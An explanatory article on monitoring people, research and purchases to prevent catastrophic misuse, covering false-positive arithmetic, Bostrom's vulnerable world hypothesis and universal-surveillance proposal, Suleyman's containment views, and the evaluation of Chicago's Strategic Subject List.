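# Risk scoring and monitoring of people, research and cloud computing to prevent catastrophic misuse

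## What is monitored, and why rare threats are hard to predict

Monitoring for catastrophic misuse means watching materials, research or people closely enough to stop someone who intends to use a technology to cause mass death or comparable damage. Supporters fear that some technologies, usually engineered pathogens in their examples, could let one person or a small group do this. Police mostly investigate crimes after they happen, but an arrest does little good after an attack that kills a million people, so supporters want to detect the attempt beforehand. Monitoring is part of containment, the wider effort to keep a dangerous technology away from those who would misuse it. Containment also includes restrictions such as locks and licences. Proposals for monitoring range from background checks in a few laboratories to the universal surveillance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses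 in connection with his vulnerable world hypothesis.

Materials and transactions are the easiest to monitor. An order for synthetic DNA or a rental of computing power leaves a record because the seller has to know what to supply and whom to bill. The seller can also screen customers by checking who they are and whether they have a legitimate purpose for the purchase. Research projects can be monitored too, by having a funder or university committee read the plan for an experiment and consider whether the results could help someone kill people. This can stop well-meaning scientists from creating something dangerous, but it depends on them submitting the plan, which someone planning a massacre has no reason to do.

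People can also be monitored directly, through their messages, travel, contacts and criminal records. This can identify a plotter who has not bought anything yet, but it is the most intrusive option and its evidence is the hardest to interpret. Terrorist plots have common warning signs, as the security writer Schneier (2007) observed in *How to Not Catch Terrorists*, but innocent events have them too, and the pattern looks obvious only afterwards.

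### From a score to an arrest

Most of these systems work in steps, starting with a risk score, which is a number or rank that estimates how likely a person, order or activity is to be dangerous. Somebody chooses a threshold, and a score above it produces a flag, a signal that the case needs a closer look. A referral passes the flagged case to police or another authority that can act. The intervention is what that authority then does, such as a phone call, a blocked sale or an arrest.

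Monitoring can fail even when human reviewers catch a detector's mistake. In October 2025, a camera system at a Baltimore County high school mistook a crisp packet in a 17-year-old's pocket for a gun, and officers drew their weapons and handcuffed him, according to Salon's *AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026). Any detector will sometimes make such mistakes. But staff had already reviewed the footage and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, and the police still came, according to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*.

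OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, drew criticism in Canada for not initially telling police about the chatbot activity of the person who later committed the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting (CityNews, *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review*, 2026).

Laws can also make a flag lead to police almost automatically. Wilkins writes in *AI Surveillance Systems Are Causing a Staggering Number of Wrongful Arrests* that Gaggle, a program that scans students' school accounts, raised over 1,200 flags in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that two thirds were non-issues. Schools can dismiss many such flags, but Florida requires schools to inform police when a student hints at violence in any form. In Polk County, where Gaggle flagged some 500 students over four years, authorities arrested or involuntarily hospitalised at least 72.

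### The arithmetic of rare events

Four quantities decide how much a flag is worth. The base rate is the share of real threats in the whole group under watch. Sensitivity is the share of real threats that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real threats, and it is the one an officer holding a flag needs to know. With *b* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false positive rate:

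$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \times s}{b \times s + (1-b) \times f}$$

The numerator is the fraction of the whole group that is both dangerous and flagged. The denominator adds the fraction that is harmless but flagged.

In a hypothetical country of 50 million people, 50 are plotting a catastrophic attack. The government has a very accurate detector, with a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags about 50 plotters and 0.1% of everyone else, about 50,000 people, so roughly one in 1,000 of the people flagged is a plotter.

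Suppose the same detector screens 10,000 people with special access, such as the staff of laboratories that hold deadly viruses, and 10 of them are dangerous.

| | Whole population | People with special access |
|---|---|---|
| People watched | 50,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous people | 50 | 10 |
| Dangerous people flagged | about 50 | about 10 |
| Harmless people flagged | about 50,000 | about 10 |
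| Precision | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 2 |

The same detector became more precise only because narrowing the group raised the base rate from one in a million to one in a thousand. To match that precision across the whole population, engineers would have to cut its false positive rate a thousandfold.

Monitoring a narrower group can miss threats outside it. If the ten dangerous insiders are among the original fifty plotters, no one is monitoring the other forty. Narrowing also requires some fact, known in advance, that identifies a riskier group. Access to a dangerous technology is such a fact only while few people have it. As the technology gets cheaper, the group grows and the advantage of narrowing shrinks.

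Real tools for detecting dangerous people are much less accurate than the invented one. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) measures them by their likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. It shows how many times more likely a tool is to flag a dangerous person than a harmless one. The invented detector has a ratio of 990. Using Florida data, Pollanen calculated a ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States. COMPAS flagged 39.6% of the people who went on to reoffend violently and 9.2% of those who did not. Because violent reoffending was fairly common in that group, at 17.3%, 47% of the flags were correct. At a base rate of 3%, only 12% would be. Among the 10,000 laboratory staff, a tool with the same accuracy would flag about four of the ten dangerous people and about 920 harmless ones. Rescaling the scores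 would not help, because people would stay ranked in the same order.

False flags are also spread unevenly. Many tools count recorded "risk factors" such as past arrests, and heavily policed people collect more of these whether or not they are dangerous. Pollanen worked through a hypothetical case with two groups, each with a base rate of 3%. Harmless people had any given risk factor 15% of the time in the first group and 35% of the time in the second. The same tool, with the same sensitivity in both groups, produced flags that were correct 64% of the time in the first group and 11% of the time in the second.

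Defenders of mass screening reasonably reply to this arithmetic that nobody sensible would act on a single pass. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) told a US Senate committee that real systems start from a higher-risk group and screen in stages, looking harder at fewer people each time. Suppose a second check on the 50,050 people flagged in the invented country catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That leaves about 45 plotters and 500 harmless people, so about one flag in 12 would be correct. The policy institute Chatham House (2019) also argued that accurate prediction might reduce the number of people who face invasive monitoring.

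The second check has to make different mistakes from the first. If both flag the same odd but innocent behaviour, the second mostly repeats the first one's errors. *Information Awareness* (Jensen, Rattigan and Blau, 2003) simulated a staged system on 1,000 groups of five people, with 2% of the groups hostile and people linked by things like calls or payments. The second pass averaged each person's score with the scores of their contacts. It beat the first pass at every threshold, because a hostile person with an innocuous score tended to have hostile contacts. The paper reports that the method gives almost no advantage against attackers who have no contact with other attackers. That is a serious gap for preventing catastrophic misuse, because lone attackers are a large part of the fear.

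### When a flag is worth acting on

A system with low precision can still be useful. Card companies, for example, tolerate frequent false alarms. Schneier (2005) pointed out in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* that a false alarm about a stolen card leads to a phone call, while one about a terrorist plot leads to a police investigation.

The general rule is that acting on a flag is worthwhile when

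precision × chance of stopping the harm × expected loss > cost of acting on one flag.

The expected loss here is the damage that a real plotter would do on average if left alone. Say that a plotter has a one in 1,000 chance of bringing off an attack that does $10 billion of damage, which makes the expected loss $10 million. Say also that a phone call costs $50 and has a 10% chance of putting a real plotter off, while an arrest costs $50,000, counting the harm to the person arrested, and works 90% of the time. (All of these numbers are invented.)

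| | Phone call | Arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting on one flag | $50 | $50,000 |
| Expected benefit if 1 flag in 1,000 is right | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| Expected benefit if 1 flag in 2 is right | $500,000 | $4,500,000 |

When one flag in 1,000 is correct, the phone call does twenty times as much good as harm, but the arrest does more harm than good. Among the laboratory staff, both do more good than harm.

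Medicine has used this kind of reasoning for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two cut-offs for the probability that a patient has a suspected disease. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower cut-off, orders another test between the two, and treats above the higher one. The cut-off for treating can be quite low. In an example from *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, an undetected disease counts as a loss of 95, a detected one as 15 and an unneeded intervention as 5, so intervening has the lower expected loss whenever the risk is above about 6%. For monitoring, the natural counterpart to the extra test is a cheap, unobtrusive check, with coercive measures reserved for much stronger evidence.

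Police do not always follow that order, even though a roadside stop burdens the driver much more than a phone call. American police have been stopping drivers because software flagged their travel history as suspicious, according to an October 2026 report by the American Civil Liberties Union, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over because AI algorithms deem their driving patterns*.

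Under this rule, however, a big enough possible loss justifies almost any intrusion. If the plotter's chance of success rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the expected loss becomes $1 billion. An arrest then has an expected benefit of $900,000 even when only one flag in 1,000 is right, so the rule justifies arresting 50,000 harmless people to catch 50 plotters. Much of the disagreement about monitoring stems from this problem, because nobody has good evidence about how big the possible loss is.

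The rule has two limits. First, courts do not decide questions of liberty by expected loss alone. Under US federal law, a judge needs "clear and convincing evidence" that a defendant is dangerous before detaining them until trial, and in a survey that Pollanen cites, federal judges put that standard at about 75% certainty. The flags on the laboratory staff are right half the time, so even they would not meet that standard on their own. Second, Taipale, who favours the technology, wanted flags to serve only as leads for investigators and never to trigger a serious penalty automatically.

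The other limit is investigators' time. Spending a week on each of 50,000 flags would occupy about 1,000 investigators for a year and keep them from following better leads. Frequent false alarms also lead people to ignore real ones. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) lists this effect, known as alarm fatigue, among the costs of low precision. Overreaction can also do harm beyond the individual cases. The US National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) treats a disproportionate response as a serious threat that could damage society more than terrorists would.

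### No past cases to learn from

The examples so far have assumed a sensitivity of 99%, but nobody could check that figure for an event that has almost never happened.

A prediction program normally learns from past cases that someone has already labelled dangerous or harmless. Jonas and Harper (2006) noted in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that models for detecting card and identity fraud draw on many thousands of known cases a year, whereas major terrorist attacks come every few years and each has its own plan. Attacks with engineered pathogens offer even less to learn from. A program trained on data with so few dangerous cases can be highly accurate without detecting any threats. In the invented country, a system that never flags anybody is right about 99.9999% of the population.

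Baggage screeners have plenty of real examples to learn from, because travellers constantly pack forbidden items by mistake, and an inspector can open any bag to check what it contains. Inspectors can also open a random sample of the bags that the machine passed to estimate how much it missed. The National Research Council's *Data Mining and Information Fusion* (2008), an appendix to the same report, compares baggage screening with detecting terrorists and finds that almost none of these advantages carry over. Investigators can estimate the false positive rate by looking into a sample of the people flagged, though that takes a lot of work. Estimating how many plotters the system missed is far harder, because a random sample of unflagged people will almost certainly contain no plotters.

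Even a handful of past cases would provide little evidence of how reliably a system detects plotters. If it had correctly flagged all ten plotters ever known, its true sensitivity could still plausibly be as low as 74%, since a system with that sensitivity would flag all ten about one time in twenty.

Looking for anything unusual instead would also flag ordinary people, who do unusual things all the time, such as travelling somewhere new or withdrawing more money than ever before. The Council explained that adding more data makes this worse, because the more characteristics a system considers together, the more likely any given person's combination is to be rare. Jonas and Harper added that terrorists could defeat such a system by acting as normally as possible.

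Another way is for analysts to invent the missing cases by adding fictional plotters to the data and training the program to find them. The program learns to reproduce the analysts' judgments very quickly across millions of records, but it has the same blind spots about new kinds of attack.

Taipale thought critics overstated the problem of predicting rare attacks. The steps leading up to attacks are less rare, and a system can learn to recognise identity theft, weapons purchases or front companies from real examples. Red teams, specialists who play the attacker, can fill in more of the pattern from training manuals and earlier plots. This is the best answer available, but it depends on a preparatory step that attackers cannot easily skip and harmless people seldom take, so it works better for some threats than for others. Buying the DNA of a deadly virus might be such a step, but reading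 about the virus would not, because students and worried citizens do that every day.

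## Bostrom's argument for universal surveillance

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers what would happen if people could make a weapon of mass destruction at home from ordinary materials. Sellers would have nothing suspicious to report, and police would have no small group to focus on. Bostrom concluded that a general defence against such technologies would require governments to watch everybody, everywhere, all the time. He left open whether they should do it, although many readers have taken the paper as a recommendation.

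### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

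Bostrom's main example of luck is nuclear weapons. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have the weapons. Physicists could not have known before doing the research that a bomb would be so hard to make. So he imagines that Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

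Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why. The US government could close every physics department, but some of the dismissed physicists would work out why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. The government could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. In Bostrom's optimistic version, extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious destroy many cities, and the survivors live without electricity or glass, under constant police raids. In the pessimistic version, law and order collapse altogether.

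When Bostrom presented the idea at a TED conference in April 2019, the host, Chris Anderson, objected that if nuclear explosions were that easy, they would have happened naturally long ago. Bostrom answered that people easily do things that never happen by chance, such as stacking ten blocks, according to the transcript on Amara, a subtitling site. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a more physical example. On a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating, fire would be almost unknown. An inhabitant who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a very hot spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly, and the example is not evidence that Earth has an equivalent. But it answers Anderson's objection, because the planet could stay safe for ages until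 somebody understood its chemistry.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three parts:

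- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when over 99% of the population strongly opposes what they are doing.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

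He then sorts the possible black balls by how they would do their damage.

| Type | Example | How the devastation happens | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nuclear bombs | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can cause it | Preventive policing, with global governance to make every state take part |
| Type-2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Powerful states have strong reasons to attack | Global governance |
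| Type-2b | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Huge numbers of people each do a little harm for ordinary benefits | Global governance |
| Type-0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | A hidden danger causes an accident | More caution, at best |

The case for watching individuals comes mainly from Type-1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom says surveillance could even make Type-2a vulnerabilities worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments with strong control over their own people.

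A technology can be Type-1 even if it is harder to make than the glass-and-metal bomb, because the more damage one attack does, the fewer successful attackers it takes to destroy civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably escape. But if the same team could make a germ that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

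### Ruling out the alternatives

Bostrom argues for universal surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. He thinks stopping all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing particularly dangerous research and speeding up protective technology. He also argues that controls on materials work only while the materials are scarce, and that the threat of punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.

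Persuading potential attackers to want something else also achieves surprisingly little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5% or 10%. To see why, suppose that a million people would use such a weapon, but nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. The number needed is as likely to lie between one and ten as between ten and 100, and so on up to a million. Halving the million then saves civilisation only if the number needed is above 500,000, which is true in about 5% of cases. If only 1,000 people would use the weapon, the same calculation gives 10%. (The group sizes are invented, but the method follows Bostrom's.)

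That leaves policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who starts preparing an attack, and it has to cover every country. Bostrom writes that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to opt out. He compares a state that refused on privacy grounds, however well its other institutions worked, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

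### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "high-tech panopticon", named after a prison design in which a guard can see into every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office staffed day and night by "freedom officers".

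An officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Officers arrest or otherwise penalise people who persist in a prohibited activity after repeated warnings. Wearers may take the tag off only in places monitored by other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. Both software and people monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways a government could use the system.

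Bostrom calculated that if the price of the tags fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He did not estimate what the tags would cost in practice. He thought the system would probably save money at that price, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes. Those savings depend on using the tags for ordinary policing, so the financial case already includes mission creep, the spread of a monitoring system to new purposes.

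False alarms might not be the main obstacle, because an officer could check each one quickly by looking at the feed. If the software wrongly flagged one wearer in 1,000 each day, officers would have eight million harmless feeds to review. At five minutes each, this would take a little over 100,000 officers, a small number for the whole world. The loss of liberty would be much more serious than the staffing burden, since everyone would live under observation even if the software never flagged them.

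Bostrom also mentions a cruder policy of locking up anyone who, based on unreliable indicators, has more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He does not recommend this, but it shows that expected-loss reasoning can lead to jailing many innocent people when the possible loss is a city.

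### What Bostrom claims and what he leaves open

Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He argues that the hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason for more surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that other reasons may outweigh. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he declines to judge whether they would be good on balance.

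He made the same point after the TED conference to Cherwell, a student newspaper at Oxford. In *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, he said the paper identifies what the world would need to have a general capacity to survive a black ball, and "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". On stage he had also stressed the "massive risks" of both surveillance and global governance.

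Still, people understandably read Bostrom as an advocate of universal surveillance, because he argues that waiting for clear evidence of danger could be fatal. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anybody could use it for mass murder. Governments would then have days or even hours to respond, while a reliable surveillance network would take many years to build. He suggests that they could build the network in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a future ruler would only have to switch on.

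Bostrom's practical suggestions are much milder. He would start with background checks in certain laboratories, better tracking of equipment and stricter customer screening by biotechnology suppliers. He told the TED audience that perhaps four or five places in the world could make DNA to order, instead of every laboratory having its own machine. But he warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may not work for long.

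### Suleyman's two dangers

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, makes a related case in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. In *FROM THE PAGE* (2025), an excerpt from the book, he defines containment as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage of its development or use. He worries about accidents and side effects as well as murderers getting weapons, because inventors quickly lose control over what other people do with their inventions. The need for containment grows as technologies become more powerful, because their problems grow too.

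He thinks artificial intelligence and synthetic biology will be harder to contain than any earlier technology. They let a few people have a very large effect, develop fast, have many uses and increasingly act without human direction. They are also getting cheaper. According to extracts on LibraryThing's *Mustafa Suleyman* page, sequencing a human genome cost $1 billion in 2003 and well under $1,000 by 2022, and a benchtop machine for making DNA costs as little as $25,000.

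Suleyman expects some governments to respond to catastrophic risks with high-tech authoritarianism, but he says that dystopia is "no kind of answer at all" to catastrophe. In a passage that Scroll.in published, he argues that past totalitarian governments failed partly because they lacked the tools to control whole societies, which the new technologies might supply. He does not want to give up the technologies either, because he thinks societies need their benefits and become unstable when they stagnate. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes him as saying that people will have to walk a "narrow path" between complete openness and excessive control forever.

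Suleyman's own proposals include reliable off switches, government-funded teams to attack and test new systems, and a ban on open-source release of powerful AI models and synthetic organisms. He also praises a programme by the MIT biotechnologist Kevin Esvelt, under which institutions doing potentially dangerous research would have to take out extra insurance. A review from NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, accepted his description of the problem but thought he relied too heavily on nation-states to solve it. An admiring reader on LibraryThing made the more basic complaint that apocalyptic cults will not accept the limits Suleyman wants for everyone involved in these technologies. Bostrom's system is meant for such people, but Suleyman considers its drawbacks unacceptable.

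### How much is true by definition

Part of Bostrom's argument is nearly true by definition. A technology would not be a black ball if a cheap vaccine or a control on one scarce ingredient were enough to stop it from devastating civilisation. Granting that a Type-1 black ball exists therefore means granting that most milder defences fail, which leaves watching everyone as one of the few options.

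The dispute is over the argument's other premises. Building the system is justified only if the urn is reasonably likely to contain a Type-1 ball, and if the system would stop nearly every attempt, exist before the danger appears, and do less harm than it prevents. Bostrom argues in detail for building early, but he does not try to prove the other three.

No one has a good way to estimate the chance of a black ball, which is a serious weakness in Bostrom's case because its strength is supposed to be proportional to that chance. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's view with a "Friendly World Hypothesis" that such technologies are extremely unlikely, and notes that neither can be tested in the usual way. He suspects that people's opinions depend heavily on their training. Physicists have seen simple rules produce shocking results such as nuclear chain reactions, while economists have different intuitions.

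The system would also have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. If 8,000 people each made one attempt, a system that stopped 99.9% of attempts would still miss eight. Civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities, but perhaps not eight pandemics. No one could check in advance that the system would achieve the 99.9% rate.

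### Would anyone do it, and could less surveillance stop them?

Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that many people want to cause a global catastrophe. Those who do would also need the knowledge and the means, and nobody has yet caused one. But Bostrom argues that a Type-1 technology would by definition make the means easy to get, and then even a tiny fraction of humanity could be enough. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. These cases don't show how many people would actually use such a weapon, and his figure of one in a million is a guess. Brewer's objection is therefore strong when a catastrophe would require many separate attackers, but weak when one attacker could cause it with a germ.

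Defensive technology may be a better hope than surveillance. Fast vaccines, protective masks and cleaner indoor air could make many engineered germs much less deadly without monitoring anyone. Bostrom supports such work and says that a period of vulnerability ends once protection becomes reasonably affordable. But he replies that defences might arrive too late or might not exist for some weapons. A vaccine has to reach billions of people, while an attacker has to succeed only once. That is a fair reason not to rely on defence alone, but also to pay for defences first, since they cannot be used to jail dissidents and they help against natural epidemics too.

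Another option is to identify black balls before anyone draws them. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies and how they depend on one another, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that researchers could spot black balls early and avoid them. He compares this to the mental map that lets a mechanic find a fault without inspecting every part of a car. But researchers would lack the mechanic's experience of past failures, because nobody has seen a black ball. A good map could also help attackers. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself increase risk by producing dangerous information. The most useful parts of the map would therefore have to stay secret, which is the same problem Szilard faced.

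### The danger from the people in charge

Governments have killed far more people than terrorists have, and the panopticon would give them much greater power. Bostrom acknowledges that it could help despots prevent rebellion or let an intolerant majority persecute anyone unusual. Even under good rulers, people might become guarded and conventional in their lawful behaviour because everything they said was on record. China's surveillance in Xinjiang shows that a state can already use far less complete systems against a minority.

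Bostrom proposes dividing control of the system, so that several independent bodies would have to give permission before it could operate and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. Nielsen goes further and proposes "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would protect liberty while stopping catastrophes. He sees obvious improvements to try, which encourages him, because past surveillance agencies have rarely had outside oversight or competition. He also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet rarely seems to abuse such knowledge. But Apple, as he recognises, cannot arrest him, while the freedom officers could. Neither he nor Bostrom has a design that would keep the safeguards in place if the people controlling the system wanted to remove them.

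The gravest objection is that a bad government with this system might never lose power. Past tyrannies have lost power through revolts, coups, defeat in war and competition from freer countries. Universal surveillance would make plotting against the government nearly impossible, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. Bostrom warns that such a regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. He also counts the permanent loss of humanity's future potential as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies. His threshold for devastation is much lower, and civilisation might recover from a disaster that met it by killing 15% of humanity, so the system could replace a temporary disaster with a permanent one.

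A simple inequality shows what would have to be true for the trade to make sense. Let *p* be the chance that the system prevents a devastating attack, and *q* the amount by which it raises the chance of permanent tyranny. Let *D* and *T* be how bad those outcomes are. Leaving aside every other cost and benefit, building it is worthwhile only if

$$p \times D > q \times T$$

Suppose that *p* is 4% and permanent tyranny is five times as bad as the attack. Then the system is worth building only if it raises the chance of permanent tyranny by less than 0.8 percentage points. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

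Bostrom replies that *q* could be negative. If governments wait until a city has been destroyed, they may build a much more brutal system in a panic, so a careful project in calm times might make tyranny less likely. Even if it made tyranny somewhat more likely, he says, protection against Type-1 threats might be worth it. His reply depends on the careful system surviving the panic with its safeguards intact. But frightened leaders could take over the network their predecessors had built, and they would have it years sooner than if they had to build one. Leaving it switched off does not solve this, because it would be designed to be switched on in an emergency.

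Surveillance might also create more of the people it is supposed to stop. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Gradually expanding surveillance could start a vicious circle in which repression produces more would-be destroyers, who then seem to justify more repression. His evidence is mostly the novel and scholarship about totalitarian ideology, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, he defends Bostrom against the charge of simply promoting totalitarianism, because the measures Bostrom discusses become more repressive only as the threat grows.

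Bostrom's reasoning suggests a partial answer to the vicious circle. If halving the apocalyptic residual would lower the risk by only 5% or 10%, doubling it should not raise the risk by much more, and a working panopticon would intercept the new recruits along with the rest of the residual. The worst time would be while the network was being built, when it would be visible enough to enrage people but not yet reliable enough to stop them.

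## Chicago's list of people likely to shoot or be shot

Bostrom's freedom tags are hypothetical, but from 2012 to 2019, Chicago's police used a series of computer models to rank real people by their risk of being involved in a shooting. The city had thousands of past homicides to learn from, so predicting shootings was much easier than predicting a catastrophic attack.

The department called the ranking the Strategic Subject List. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the models, and the police received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop them, according to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The aim was to find people likely to become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. The two groups overlap a lot, but officers could not tell from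 the early scores whether they were dealing with a likely victim who needed protection or a likely gunman who needed to be stopped.

### The first 426 names

The first version relied entirely on who had been arrested with whom. If police had arrested Ann with Bob, and Bob later became a homicide victim, Ann had a first-degree link. If they had arrested Ann with Bob and Bob with Carl, and Carl became the victim, she had a second-degree link. The model added up these links over five years, giving recent ones more weight. Each extra link raised the score by more than the one before. The model therefore estimated a person's chance of being killed and did not measure whether they had ever hurt anyone.

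Staff at headquarters used police intelligence to adjust the ranking. The list was supposed to include the 20 highest-scoring people in each of the 22 districts, plus anyone whose estimated risk was at least 500 times that of the general public. On 26 March 2013, the department put 426 people on the list and left district commanders to decide what to do about them.

The commanders got very little guidance. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. They interviewed commanders or their deputies in every district and watched 48 presentations at the department's crime-review meetings. The list did not come up in more than two thirds of the presentations. In most districts, the intervention was just more contact with police. Some officers visited people on the list at home, while others approached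 those they happened to notice. Only one district had a formal programme. Its commander and someone from a non-profit that arranged services for ex-offenders visited people on the list, or their families, to warn them of the danger.

### What the evaluation found

The department would not choose names at random, which would have been the best way to test the list. But the district quotas and the adjustments at headquarters had left off many people whose scores were as high as those of people on it. Saunders and colleagues used these people to build a comparison group. The researchers started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave the most weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, arrest history, risk score and other characteristics. After weighting, the group provided about as much statistical information as a sample of 273 people. Its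 risk scores were still slightly lower than those of the listed people. The researchers corrected for this, but could not rule out differences that police records did not capture.

A year later, the people on the list were no less likely to have been shot or killed than a matched comparison group, but they were 2.88 times more likely to have been arrested for a shooting. That figure is based on only nine arrests among the listed people and five in the matched group. The police explained the difference by saying that officers investigating a shooting looked through the list for suspects, although the model behind it was designed to identify likely victims.

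A more worrying explanation would be that the extra police attention provoked violence. The researchers found no convincing evidence of this, but they couldn't rule it out, partly because four of the nine arrests had no recorded date for the shooting. Listed people were about 50% more likely to have at least one police encounter that an officer recorded on a contact card.

Homicides across the city did fall by about four a month when the list came in. To test whether the list was responsible, the researchers repeated the analysis with false starting dates. They found a similar drop using October 2012, so the decline had begun without the list.

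The list also missed nearly all of the following year's homicide victims. Three of the 405 were on it. Its sensitivity and precision for homicide victims were both under 1%, even though people on it were over 200 times as likely to be killed as residents without a criminal record. Adding everyone with a link to a past victim would have covered 67 of the 405 victims, but it would have put about 18,000 people on the list.

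Later versions seem to have predicted better. The developers reported that 29% of the 400 highest-scoring people were involved in gun violence within 18 months, whereas about 7% of the people on the original list were shot or arrested for a shooting within a year. That would be precise enough to be useful for a programme offering help, but it doesn't show how much of the city's gun violence the top 400 accounted for.

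### From 426 names to 399,412 scores

The system began as a short list and grew to score everyone arrested in the previous four years. By July 2018 that was 399,412 people. The fifth version took account of how often someone had been shot or assaulted, their age at their latest arrest, their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, whether police had recorded them as a gang member, and whether their involvement in crime was rising. Even someone arrested for speeding could have a score. The system could not score gunshot victims with no arrests, because the department's records had no identification number for victims.

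Police also began using the scores in new ways. One programme used them to help choose whom to visit and connect with social services, but under the department's rules anyone visited could face harsher charges if arrested again. Commanders could use a score as one of ten criteria for a programme that sought to convict and imprison repeat offenders. From March 2015, officers wrote scores into arrest reports. The sheriff's office had access to the scores and prosecutors sometimes received them, although senior police staff told the Office of Inspector General that no outside agency could see them.

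Many users misunderstood what a score meant. Almost any arrest could produce one, but some officers took it as proof of gang membership. One district commander thought about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were gang members. The police's own data identified 16% as confirmed members.

The Inspector General's office also found that the scores were unreliable. The department did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019, even though they were meant to predict only the next 18 months. The models counted arrests even when prosecutors had dropped the charges or a court had acquitted the person. When RAND published its evaluation of the first version, the department announced that it was already using the fifth. RAND's results did not necessarily apply to the new model, but nobody evaluated versions two to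 five to find out whether they worked.

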